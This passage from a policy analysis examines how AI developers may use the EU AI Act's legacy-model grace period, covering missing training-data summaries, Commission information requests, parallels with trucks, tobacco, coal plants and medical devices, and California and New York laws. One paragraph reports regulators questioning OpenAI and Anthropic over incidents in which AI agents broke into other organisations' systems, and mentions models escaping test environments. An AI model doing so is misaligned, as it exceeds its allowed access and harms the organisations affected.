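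Nobody outside the companies can check the denials. Maynard, who collects the training-data summaries into a public dataset, points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that there is no audit or registry of them. The summaries also contain little that would help date a pre-training run, and they are too vague for an outsider to trace which earlier models a model was built on. OpenAI reports that some of GPT-5.2's data is from as late as August 2025, but that data could have been added during post-training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names only one crawler, GPTBot, and says collection began in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so the data presumably includes material that others had collected earlier.

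OpenAI's lifecycle clause also does not identify the later releases it covers. OpenAI has separate summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and a small model called GPT-5.4 Nano, but researchers have not listed one for the full GPT-5.4. Readers cannot tell whether the GPT-5.2 summary covers that model, because OpenAI built it from GPT-5.2's pre-training run, or whether a summary is missing. Treating a new model as a version of GPT-5.2 would not delay the duty by two years, since GPT-5.2 is itself subject to the rules, but it would let a provider reuse an old disclosure for a model with different training data.

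### Anthropic's missing summaries

As of early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list by AI Accountability Lab, includes summaries for newer Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and several later models. It also names six older Anthropic models for which the Lab believes a summary was due but could not find one: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These six were consecutive releases, from August 2025 to February 2026.

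Anthropic does not appear to have explained the difference. In its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), it entered "Not applicable" under model dependencies. This presumably means that Opus 5 does not modify an earlier model, but it is less explicit than OpenAI's denial. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both legacy models, Anthropic described the training data in a few sentences of the system card, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes. Anthropic listed public web information as of March 2025, data from third parties, contractors and users who had opted in, and data it generated internally.

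The sharp division fits a claim to legacy status quite well. If Anthropic built all six models from pre-training runs already used for models on sale before August 2025, their summaries are not due until August 2027, and Opus 4.7 would be the first model from a new run. This explanation is most plausible for Opus 4.1, whose name and date make it look like an update to Opus 4. It is less plausible for Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic never released a Haiku 4, so the model would have to descend from the older Claude 3.5 Haiku or from a larger Claude model.

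It also fits a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic may have started writing summaries in mid-2026, when fines were approaching, and covered the models it then cared about most. In July Maynard found no Anthropic summary, not even for Fable 5, the company's flagship at the time. Anthropic therefore seems to have gone back and documented some models after their release, which meant choosing a cutoff. The reason it stopped between 4.6 and 4.7 is not clear from the public documents.

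### The AI Accountability Lab's counts

Different researchers have counted the summaries at different times, and their methods differ, so the figures below give only a rough picture of growth.

| When | Count by | Summaries found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | Five assessed, none from OpenAI, Google or xAI |
| July 2026 | Maynard | Summaries for 11 models from seven providers |
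| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 found, 20 missing |
| Early December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 found, 46 missing |

The first row comes from *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab, which bases its later counts on the paper's method. The Lab searches for the documents by hand and grades them on six criteria, such as completeness, correctness and accessibility, which it combines into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. The GPT-5.5 summary scored 68 per cent for transparency (C+) and 48 per cent for usefulness (D+). It lost marks mainly because OpenAI gave general descriptions where the template encourages detail.

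*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) counts a model's summary as missing if the Lab thinks one is mandatory but cannot find it. The Lab left out legacy models, whose deadline is in 2027, so it had to decide for itself which models were legacy. It calls the analysis preliminary. Opus 4.1's place on the missing list therefore reflects the Lab's opinion that the model is new, and is not independent evidence that Anthropic broke a rule.

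The numbers of known and missing summaries both roughly doubled between August and December, as developers released more models and the Lab extended its search. In August the Lab had found 66 per cent of the summaries it was looking for, and in December it had found 63 per cent. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four (gpt-oss, the video model Sora 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra).

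GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are on neither list, probably because the lists are incomplete. Grok 4 Fast, which xAI released in September 2025, is also on neither. It is less likely that the Lab left out the two GPT models because it accepts them as legacy models, since gpt-oss came out two days before GPT-5 and is on the missing list. The lists also contain some errors. For example, the Lab's page on GPT-5.5 gives its publication date as 7 August 2025, which is GPT-5's date and eight months too early.

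The Lab's count includes summaries for ten small language models in Microsoft's Phi series that the company released before the cut-off. None of these summaries can be due before August 2027. One of the ten, Phi-1 from 2023, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. That took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23, so Microsoft probably never had to write a summary for it. Without the ten Phi models, the share the Lab found in December falls to about 60 per cent.

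Microsoft's summaries for its old Phi models show that a developer can document legacy models early, so a published summary does not prove that the provider regards the model as new. Microsoft seems to have prepared these summaries without much care. The one for Phi-4 received a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest pair of grades on the list.

### GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a family of three models. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. By August the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary for Luna but none for Sol, and in December it still had not found one for Sol or Terra.

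The AI Accountability Lab considered the possibility that Luna is the base model for Sol, in which case OpenAI would not have to publish a separate summary unless the two differ significantly. This explanation did not satisfy the Lab because it believes that both models pose systemic risk, and it plans to treat such cases as separate models in future assessments.

That is stricter than the Commission's lifecycle rule, which does not depend on systemic risk. The innocent explanation is weaker on technical grounds, because Luna is the smallest and cheapest of the three, and developers more often distill a small model from a large one than build a flagship from a small model. If OpenAI pre-trained Sol and Luna separately, each needs its own summary. If it distilled Luna from Sol, the guidelines are unclear, but one would still expect the main document to be named after the flagship.

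OpenAI is unlikely to have relabelled Sol as a legacy model to get the 2027 deadline, because that would be hard to reconcile with calling the whole family new and publishing a summary for one member of it. The issue is whether one summary can cover all three models.

### Legacy status, non-compliance or poor filing

Maynard's July 2026 explanation for the missing summaries was a reasonable guess that has not held up well. He thought that timing explained most of the gaps and that the developers without summaries were mostly waiting for the 2027 deadline. His examples included Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mistral. Anthropic has since published a summary for Fable 5, and Mistral has published one for Large 3, a model that it released in December 2025 and that Open Future had criticised at the time. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* later covered xAI's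 first summary. These companies were evidently not relying on legacy status for all their missing models.

There is good evidence that summaries for a few models were simply late. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, based on OpenAI's own dates. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Google in March 2026, but Maynard had one for the model by July. Unless researchers overlooked an earlier version, Google was at least three months late.

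Open Future thought that companies were delaying to buy time, each waiting for another to publish first, and that they might also be reluctant to reveal that they all train on nearly the same data. Blankvoort and colleagues presumed that the companies were exploiting the year in which the Commission could not fine them. The dates are consistent with both explanations, but equally consistent with busy legal departments doing work that carries a penalty first. The difficulty of writing a summary is a poor excuse for companies of this size, since the Swiss AI Initiative and the small team behind Hugging Face's SmolLM3 published good ones months earlier.

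Some of the missing documents may just be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab had to do a lot of manual searching and found the relevant Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages partly by accident. OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page, *EU AI Act*, rather than from each model's documentation. At the end of July 2026, *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* claimed that this page had no link to a summary, but the Lab had found the GPT-5.5 summary through an OpenAI help page by 9 July. At least one public claim that OpenAI had disclosed nothing was therefore probably wrong.

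Poor filing is an unlikely explanation for the six summaries missing from Anthropic's record. The Lab has found many others on the page Anthropic uses, and would be unlikely to overlook six from consecutive releases. For those six, and for GPT-5, the plausible explanations are that the developer is making a legacy claim it has not announced or that it breached its duty to publish. I think a legacy claim is somewhat more likely for Opus 4.1 than for the others, but the public evidence does not settle any of these cases.

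The AI Accountability Lab found that Google uses a single summary for a broad group of models, such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", even where their training differs significantly. Google may therefore believe it has already covered some of its 14 models on the missing list. Anthropic and Mistral instead write separate summaries for models in the same family, with different market dates.

The benefit of postponing a summary also depends on how much the published summaries disclose. As of August, the Lab had found no provider that named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI gives categories such as legal resources and document-sharing services, which are of almost no use to a publisher deciding whether to sue. If the Commission tolerates such answers, the copyright advantage of legacy status is much smaller than in the earlier €2 million example, because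 a developer can comply and still disclose very little.

### The Commission's first requests

In August 2026 the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) still found it difficult to predict how the AI Office would use its new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the formal requests of 24 August were the first use of those powers.

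The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

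The copyright requests matter most for relabelling because a company without a summary now has to give the Commission a reason. If the reason is that its model is a version of one released before August 2025, the company has to make that claim to the only authority that can test it. The answers are not public. Ignoring the first request doesn't lead to an immediate fine, but according to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request and fine a company that ignores it.

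More developers have published summaries since then. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which the AI Accountability Lab had found one. By December, the lab's list also included DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The requests, or the general start of enforcement three weeks before them, may have prompted these three to publish.

The Commission's most visible action has concerned security. At a press briefing on 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. That information would help identify which models have legacy status, because the status depends on when a model was released there.

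In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. One incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the rules cover models that escape from a testing environment. Resolving this dispute may not clarify the grace period, because it concerns where a model was running,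 not when it was released.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a finding of breach against any model provider. It also had not said publicly whether it regards GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 as a legacy model. If it accepts that they are, it does not need to act before August 2027. By then, AI Accountability Lab's missing list may matter much less in practice, because the companies will have retired many of the models on it.

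## How other industries behaved before rules took effect

Cut-off dates have produced much clearer responses in other industries than the EU's date did among AI developers. US trucking companies bought tens of thousands of trucks early to avoid an emission standard, and owners of exempt coal plants kept them running for decades.

### Heavy trucks before the 2007 emission standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised a rule that cut the soot and nitrogen oxide limits for heavy diesel engines by about 90 per cent each, starting with the 2007 model year. The new limits applied only to new vehicles, so a truck bought before they took effect was exempt for as long as it lasted.

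The EPA expected the new trucks to cost $3,230 more to buy and $4,600 more to run over their lifetime. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, buying a $100,000 truck six months early costs about $5,000 in interest, so a company that would soon need the truck anyway could save money by buying it before the rules took effect.

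Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. They compared sales just before and after the standard took effect with the sales predicted from economic output, the oil price, the season and the year. Companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before the standard, and about 5,230 fewer a month in the seven months after it. The increase was roughly 31 per cent of average monthly sales, which were about 14,400. In total, companies bought about 31,000 more trucks than predicted before the standard and about 37,000 fewer after it. The difference is within the margin of error, so buyers seem to have changed the timing of their purchases but not the total number.

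The size of the spike is uncertain. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins varied the length of the period, their estimate ranged from about 2,200 to 7,400 trucks a month. Oil prices rose by 66 per cent in 2007, which makes the effect of the standard hard to isolate. The study also had no good comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time.

The study may also have the wrong date. It has the standard taking effect in July 2007, but FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005), a trade article, put the changeover in January. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported in March 2007 that buyers had already shifted purchases from 2007 into 2006. If January is right, six of the seven months that the study counts as "before" came after the changeover. Sales may still have been high in those months because dealers had stocked up on trucks with the older engines.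 But the study adjusts for each year's average sales, which would hide much of a shift in purchases between the two years. *2007 Truck Market* cites an industry estimate of about 55,000 early purchases, which is cruder but does not have this problem.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no response to the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010 as strong as the one to the 2007 standard. They suggest that the 2007 standard was different because it cost the most and relied on technology that many trucking companies did not know and may not have trusted. But Lam and Bausell (2007) found that US and Canadian production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before the 2002 standard, so there was probably some response to that standard too.

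The sales data and trade reports make it very likely that the 2007 engine standard prompted a lot of early buying, though the exact size and timing are unclear. Not everyone accepts that companies bought early. ERM (2022), a consultancy, found no effect on manufacturing employment around four engine standards, including the 2007 one, but employment is a weak test because factories can handle a temporary surge with overtime. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022), an industry analyst said it was nonsense to claim that early buying never happened.

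Buying trucks early, before an emissions rule takes effect, could raise or lower total pollution. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, the trucks bought early lower freight rates, which makes the oldest and dirtiest trucks unprofitable, so their owners retire them sooner. But the trucks bought early also pollute more than compliant ones would have, for as long as they run. The study did not measure the net effect.

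### Tobacco products and claims of equivalence

Tobacco companies had reason both to introduce products early and to describe them as equivalent to older ones. A US law of June 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco and required FDA approval for new products, but exempted products already on sale on 15 February 2007. Because this lookback date was more than two years before the law, companies couldn't rush out a product to qualify.

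But Congress also added a second, provisional exemption. A company could keep selling a product introduced after that date and before 22 March 2011 if it filed a report by 22 March claiming "substantial equivalence" to an older product. The company had to show that the two products had the same characteristics, or that their differences did not raise different questions of public health. Sales could continue unless the FDA rejected the claim. A company that filed later needed the FDA's approval before selling its product. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a 2009 article, listed both exemptions among the law's drawbacks.

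The FDA received nearly 3,600 provisional reports, almost all in the last few days (FDA 2018). GAO, Congress's audit office, counted only 3,165 in *New Tobacco Products* (2013). Part of the gap may come from reports that the FDA later divided. For example, ten report numbers in the FDA's *TPL Review for SE0000925, SE0010225-SE0010233* trace back to a single report filed on 17 March 2011 for "New Brand Cigarettes". The review lists the names, lengths and diameters of comparison products as not provided, so a company could apparently secure provisional status with a report that contained very little detail.

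By March 2018, seven years after the deadline, the FDA had decided few of the claims on their merits.

| What became of the provisional reports | Number |
| --- | --- |
| FDA found the product equivalent | 107 |
| FDA found it not equivalent, so sales had to stop | 84 |
| Company withdrew the report | 847 |
| FDA refused to accept the report, or the report was cancelled | 37 |
| Still awaiting a decision | About 1,000 |
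| Removed from review without a decision | About 1,500 |

The FDA rejected 44 per cent of the 191 claims it decided on their merits. The rate would probably have been lower among the rest, because the FDA gave priority to the products that seemed most likely to raise new health questions. It dropped about 1,500 reports because those products seemed less likely to do so. Many of those reports were for cigarettes whose only change was a switch to paper less likely to cause fires.

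Delay helped companies with provisional products because they could keep selling them. About four and a half years after the deadline, Notice & Comment, a legal blog, counted only 23 final decisions on provisional reports, all against the product. The FDA had given priority to later reports, whose products were not yet on sale. It eventually rejected four R.J. Reynolds products that had entered the market during the provisional period. According to CSP Daily News, one reason was that the company had not justified higher yields of harmful substances.

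The rush of reports suggests that companies will claim equivalence in large numbers when filing is easy and sales can continue in the meantime. It does not show how many products companies introduced earlier than planned, because companies often file at the last minute, and a report filed in March 2011 could concern a cigarette that had been on sale since 2008. Easy filing can also overwhelm a regulator. For a later deadline, in September 2020, the FDA had to process applications for more than 4.8 million products from over 230 companies.

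The FDA attached conditions to the tobacco products it removed from review. Companies may sell these products only if they leave them unchanged, and may not use them as the comparison for another product's claim. The FDA can also reopen a case if it suspects that the product was not really on sale before the cut-off, which addresses token releases similar to the Lisbon one.

### Old power plants and "routine maintenance"

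In 1970 Congress required new US power plants to meet pollution standards and exempted existing ones. It expected owners to replace the old plants over time. In 1977 it created New Source Review, under which an old plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a "major modification". Routine maintenance does not count, which gave owners a reason to describe large projects as maintenance.

The old plants lasted much longer than Congress had expected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, companies had built coal plants to last 30 to 40 years, but by the early 1980s they could refurbish them and keep them in regular use. Refurbishing became more attractive than building a new plant with full pollution controls. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) shows that in 2004, 45 per cent of the capacity of large coal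 units still had no controls for either sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year.

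The dispute over what counted as maintenance lasted decades. In 1988 the EPA decided that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine, and a court agreed in 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity*, on 3 November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities over other projects, and the EPA issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. Some of the projects were 15 to 20 years old. The government wanted the owners to install modern controls or close the plants, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation.

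The utilities said the EPA was redefining ordinary repairs, such as replacing steam tubes and turbine blades. They had a point that the rule was vague, though the vagueness also suited owners who wanted to extend a plant's life without installing controls. Some companies settled. Virginia Power, which was not sued in 1999 but had received a notice of violation, agreed to install controls at three plants and pay a $5.3 million penalty, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Strategies for Reducing Multiple Emissions from Power Plants*.

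In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that treated equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the plant's capital cost. An owner could have rebuilt much of a plant over several years without losing the exemption. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

Utilities also argued that strict enforcement would make owners afraid to maintain their plants, which would then burn more fuel. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) tested this with data on nearly 900 coal units at more than 300 plants. Some plants already had scrubbers, the most expensive equipment that New Source Review could require, so their owners had little to fear from losing the exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram compared these plants with those without scrubbers from 1998 to 2002, when enforcement was strict.

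In one version of the analysis, owners cut capital spending at plants without scrubbers by 6.1 per cent relative to the others, but several other versions found no statistically significant reduction. The analysis found no clear effect on operations and maintenance spending, and the data ruled out even a 1 per cent loss of fuel efficiency. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), also concluded that strict enforcement reduced capital spending at vulnerable plants. The utilities' warnings about wasted fuel therefore look exaggerated, although a longer period of strict enforcement might have done more damage.

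In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007) found that emissions fell by about 10 per cent at plants that were more likely to be sued, which suggests that the threat of enforcement led some owners to cut emissions.

### Medical devices that manufacturers may not change

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also lets manufacturers keep selling older products for a limited time after the new rules apply, using certificates issued under the old rules. If a manufacturer significantly changes a device's design or intended purpose, it needs a new certificate before it can sell the changed version.

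National regulators and the Commission explained what "significant" means in guidance first published in March 2020 and revised in 2023. Extending a device's use to a new group of patients is a significant change, but restricting its use to fewer patients is not. For software, a manufacturer may correct errors and install security updates, but may not add a diagnostic feature, change an algorithm in a way that affects how the device works, or replace a user's decision with automatic control. The guidance also allows design changes that a national authority has accepted as a correction to a safety problem.

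Under this test, a provider of a legacy AI model could fix a security flaw but probably could not release a much more capable version. The disadvantage is that a manufacturer may hold back a useful improvement until it has a new certificate, leaving patients with the older design.

The EU has prolonged this freeze, which should have lasted three years and can now last more than seven. The new rules were due to apply in May 2020, but legislators postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. Old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, the private bodies that certify devices had issued only about 2,000 certificates under the new rules, while nearly 23,000 old ones were due to expire. In 2023 legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

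Extensions also affect how companies respond to the next deadline. A manufacturer that paid for early certification in 2022 saw competitors get several more years to comply. Legislators limited the advantage of waiting by requiring manufacturers to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and to sign an agreement with a certifier by that September.

Manufacturers could also gain time by renewing an old certificate shortly before the new rules applied in May 2021. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire between January and May 2024, but this is only weak evidence that many manufacturers renewed early. Certificates normally lasted up to five years, and the 2024 limit cut short any issued after May 2019, so many would have expired together even without early renewals.

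### When timing responses are large

| Case | Cost of acting early | Useful life of the exempt product | Checking for a change | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy trucks | Interest on a purchase made months early | Many years | Easy, since the engine's age is on record | About six years |
| Tobacco | A report, plus an earlier launch for some products | No fixed limit | Slow, since the FDA must compare two products | 21 months for the provisional exemption |
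| Coal plants | None, since the plants already existed | Decades | Difficult, since repairs can extend a plant's life | Rule known since 1977, stricter enforcement from 1998 |
| Medical devices | Renewing an old certificate | Often years | Moderate, since certifiers know the design | About four years before the rules applied |
| AI models | Rushed testing, or the cost of a token release | Usually one to two years on the developer's own API | Difficult without training records | One year from the Act's entry into force |

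The size of the saving seems to matter most. The truck standards are the best evidence, because the industry and the product stayed much the same while the cost of compliance varied, and the most expensive standard produced the clearest response. A surcharge of $7,000 to $10,000 added roughly 7 to 10 per cent to the price of a $100,000 truck. The Future Society's figure for a large AI model was only 0.42 per cent, so AI developers have much less reason to hurry, unless copyright risk makes the real saving far larger.

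A long product life makes an exemption more valuable. The owner of an exempt boiler could avoid the cost of a scrubber for decades, whereas AI developers retire most commercial models before the grace period ends. Truck buyers also had reason to prefer the older engines because they did not trust the new technology. AI customers usually want the newest model, so a legacy model quickly loses value if its developer does not improve it. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since people can keep using them for years.

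Acting early is also harder for an AI developer than for a truck buyer. Trucking companies could order trucks that factories were already making, but a developer has to finish building its model first, so a year's notice helps only if the model can be ready within that year.

Even short notice can produce a large response when people can buy the exempt product immediately. Sweden announced a tax change for new cars seven months in advance, and *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets* found that households and companies still brought forward purchases of more polluting cars. Uncertainty about whether a rule will take effect may weaken the response. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* that some fleets were considering only a small early purchase after a year of doubt about whether the EPA would delay its 2027 truck standards.

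Relabelling depends more on how easily a regulator can check a change. A truck buyer could hardly pass off a 2008 engine as a 2006 one, so companies had to buy early to benefit. Power companies could argue for years about whether replacing steam tubes was a repair. AI models are closer to power plants in this respect, but the Commission can demand training records, which should settle most cases faster than the American courts did.

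Under the lifecycle rule, AI developers also have more freedom to change an exempt product than coal plant owners or medical device manufacturers have, which partly makes up for the short commercial life of AI models.

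## Duties that attach to the developer, to training or to modified versions

A developer gains nothing from releasing a model early if its duties don't depend on the release date. California and New York attach most of their duties to the company and some to each substantial update. The EU has a grace period, but it also requires developers to give notice of the largest models while they are still in training.

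### Duties on the developer in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for its "frontier models", and the Act does not exempt older models.

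The company explains in the framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

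A company that released a model on 31 December 2025 therefore had to cover it in its framework the next day. Relabelling the model would not have avoided these duties either, because the older model was not exempt from them.

The Act still leaves gaps. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model does not need a framework. It has to report incidents, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The $500 million threshold for large developers also applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes it in March 2026 does not count as large until January 2027.

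Another weakness is that the public learns less about each model, even though duties attached to the company cover all of them. A framework describes a company's general approach and may contain very little about any particular model. The Act does not require a developer to publish a separate assessment of a model that was already on sale and that it leaves unchanged.

### New York's RAISE Act as amended

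New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, the governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original rules with ones that use SB 53's definitions and much of its wording, so older summaries of the Act can mislead.

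The amendment also set the effective date at 1 January 2027. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after its enactment, so it may technically have been in force for eight days before the governor signed the amendment.

New York added a duty that clearly covers older models. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A company still running a 2025 model in January 2027 is operating it, so it has to file. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the unpaid share of costs. For other breaches, such as failing to publish a framework, the maximum penalty is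 $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for later ones.

The Act requires the disclosure statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. But the New York State Senate bill lets the regulator ask for more. If the regulator asked for each model's release date and the pre-training run behind it, it would have the information that outsiders lack about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

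No federal law appears to have overridden either state's Act as of early December 2026, though federal politicians have tried. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order cannot repeal state laws, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress to override them.

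Congress has considered at least two drafts that would override state AI laws. House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed one in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The other is a Senate draft from September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

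A three-year pause would create its own transition problem. When it ended, the framework duty would apply again to every model at once. But both states require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a developer might never have to publish one for a model released during the pause.

### Duties during training

The EU AI Act's notification duty can begin before a model is trained. The European Commission tells providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how they reached it.

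The Commission applied the notification duty to unreleased models, whether they were finished, in training or only planned on 2 August 2025. A provider that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP from June to November 2025 could not have avoided notification by changing its training schedule. It would have had to release the model in the EU before 2 August, while the model was still in training.

The notification duty therefore does not stop providers from releasing a finished model early, because the grace period defers notification along with the other duties. It is more useful for preventing providers from relabelling a new model as an update to an old one. A provider that notified the Commission of a new pre-training run in March 2026 could hardly claim in September that the resulting model was an update to one from 2025. But a provider that heavily post-trains a legacy model has no new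 run to report, since the Commission treats the result as the same model. The Commission must also protect trade secrets in the notifications, so customers and researchers may never see them.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used training as a trigger. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop models above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report current and planned training, safety test results, and who held the model's weights and how they protected them. Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, so releasing a model did not end the duty.

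Developers could not have escaped the order by releasing models early, but it was weak because the next president could cancel it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol before the first training run. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists the pre-training procedures and the shutdown capability among the stricter requirements that SB 53 left out.

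A duty like this gives developers a reason to rush the start of training rather than the release. If such a law applied from 1 January, a developer could start a run on 30 December without the required safeguards. It could begin with a nominal run on a few chips and add the rest in February. Regulators would find this harder to detect than a nominal release, which involves a customer. SB 1047 reduced the problem by adding further duties that applied before the developer used or released the model. The Commission avoided it in August 2025 by covering unreleased models at every stage of training, so developers could not escape the duties by starting a run early.

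### Duties on modified versions

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to produce a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

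Relabelling is much less useful under this rule, because a new model and a substantially modified version require the same report. Early release still helps, since a model deployed on 31 December 2025 and never substantially modified does not need a report in California. This saves large developers little work, because they were mostly publishing system cards already.

California also makes it harder to stay under the compute threshold by training in stages. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and later adds 0.2 × 10^26, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model. The updated version presumably needs a transparency report when it is deployed, because that is the developer's first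 deployment of the model as a frontier model. The AI Act is less clear about a legacy model that crosses the Act's threshold through an update.

SB 53 covers changes by third parties less well than the EU's one-third criterion, which at least covers the largest ones. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model with little compute probably doesn't meet that definition, even if the combined total is above 10^26 FLOP. There may then be no one who has to report on the modified version, however dangerous it is.

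### Who decides what is substantial

The developer mostly decides whether a model has been "substantially modified". Neither state's Act defines the term, but both require a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a report.

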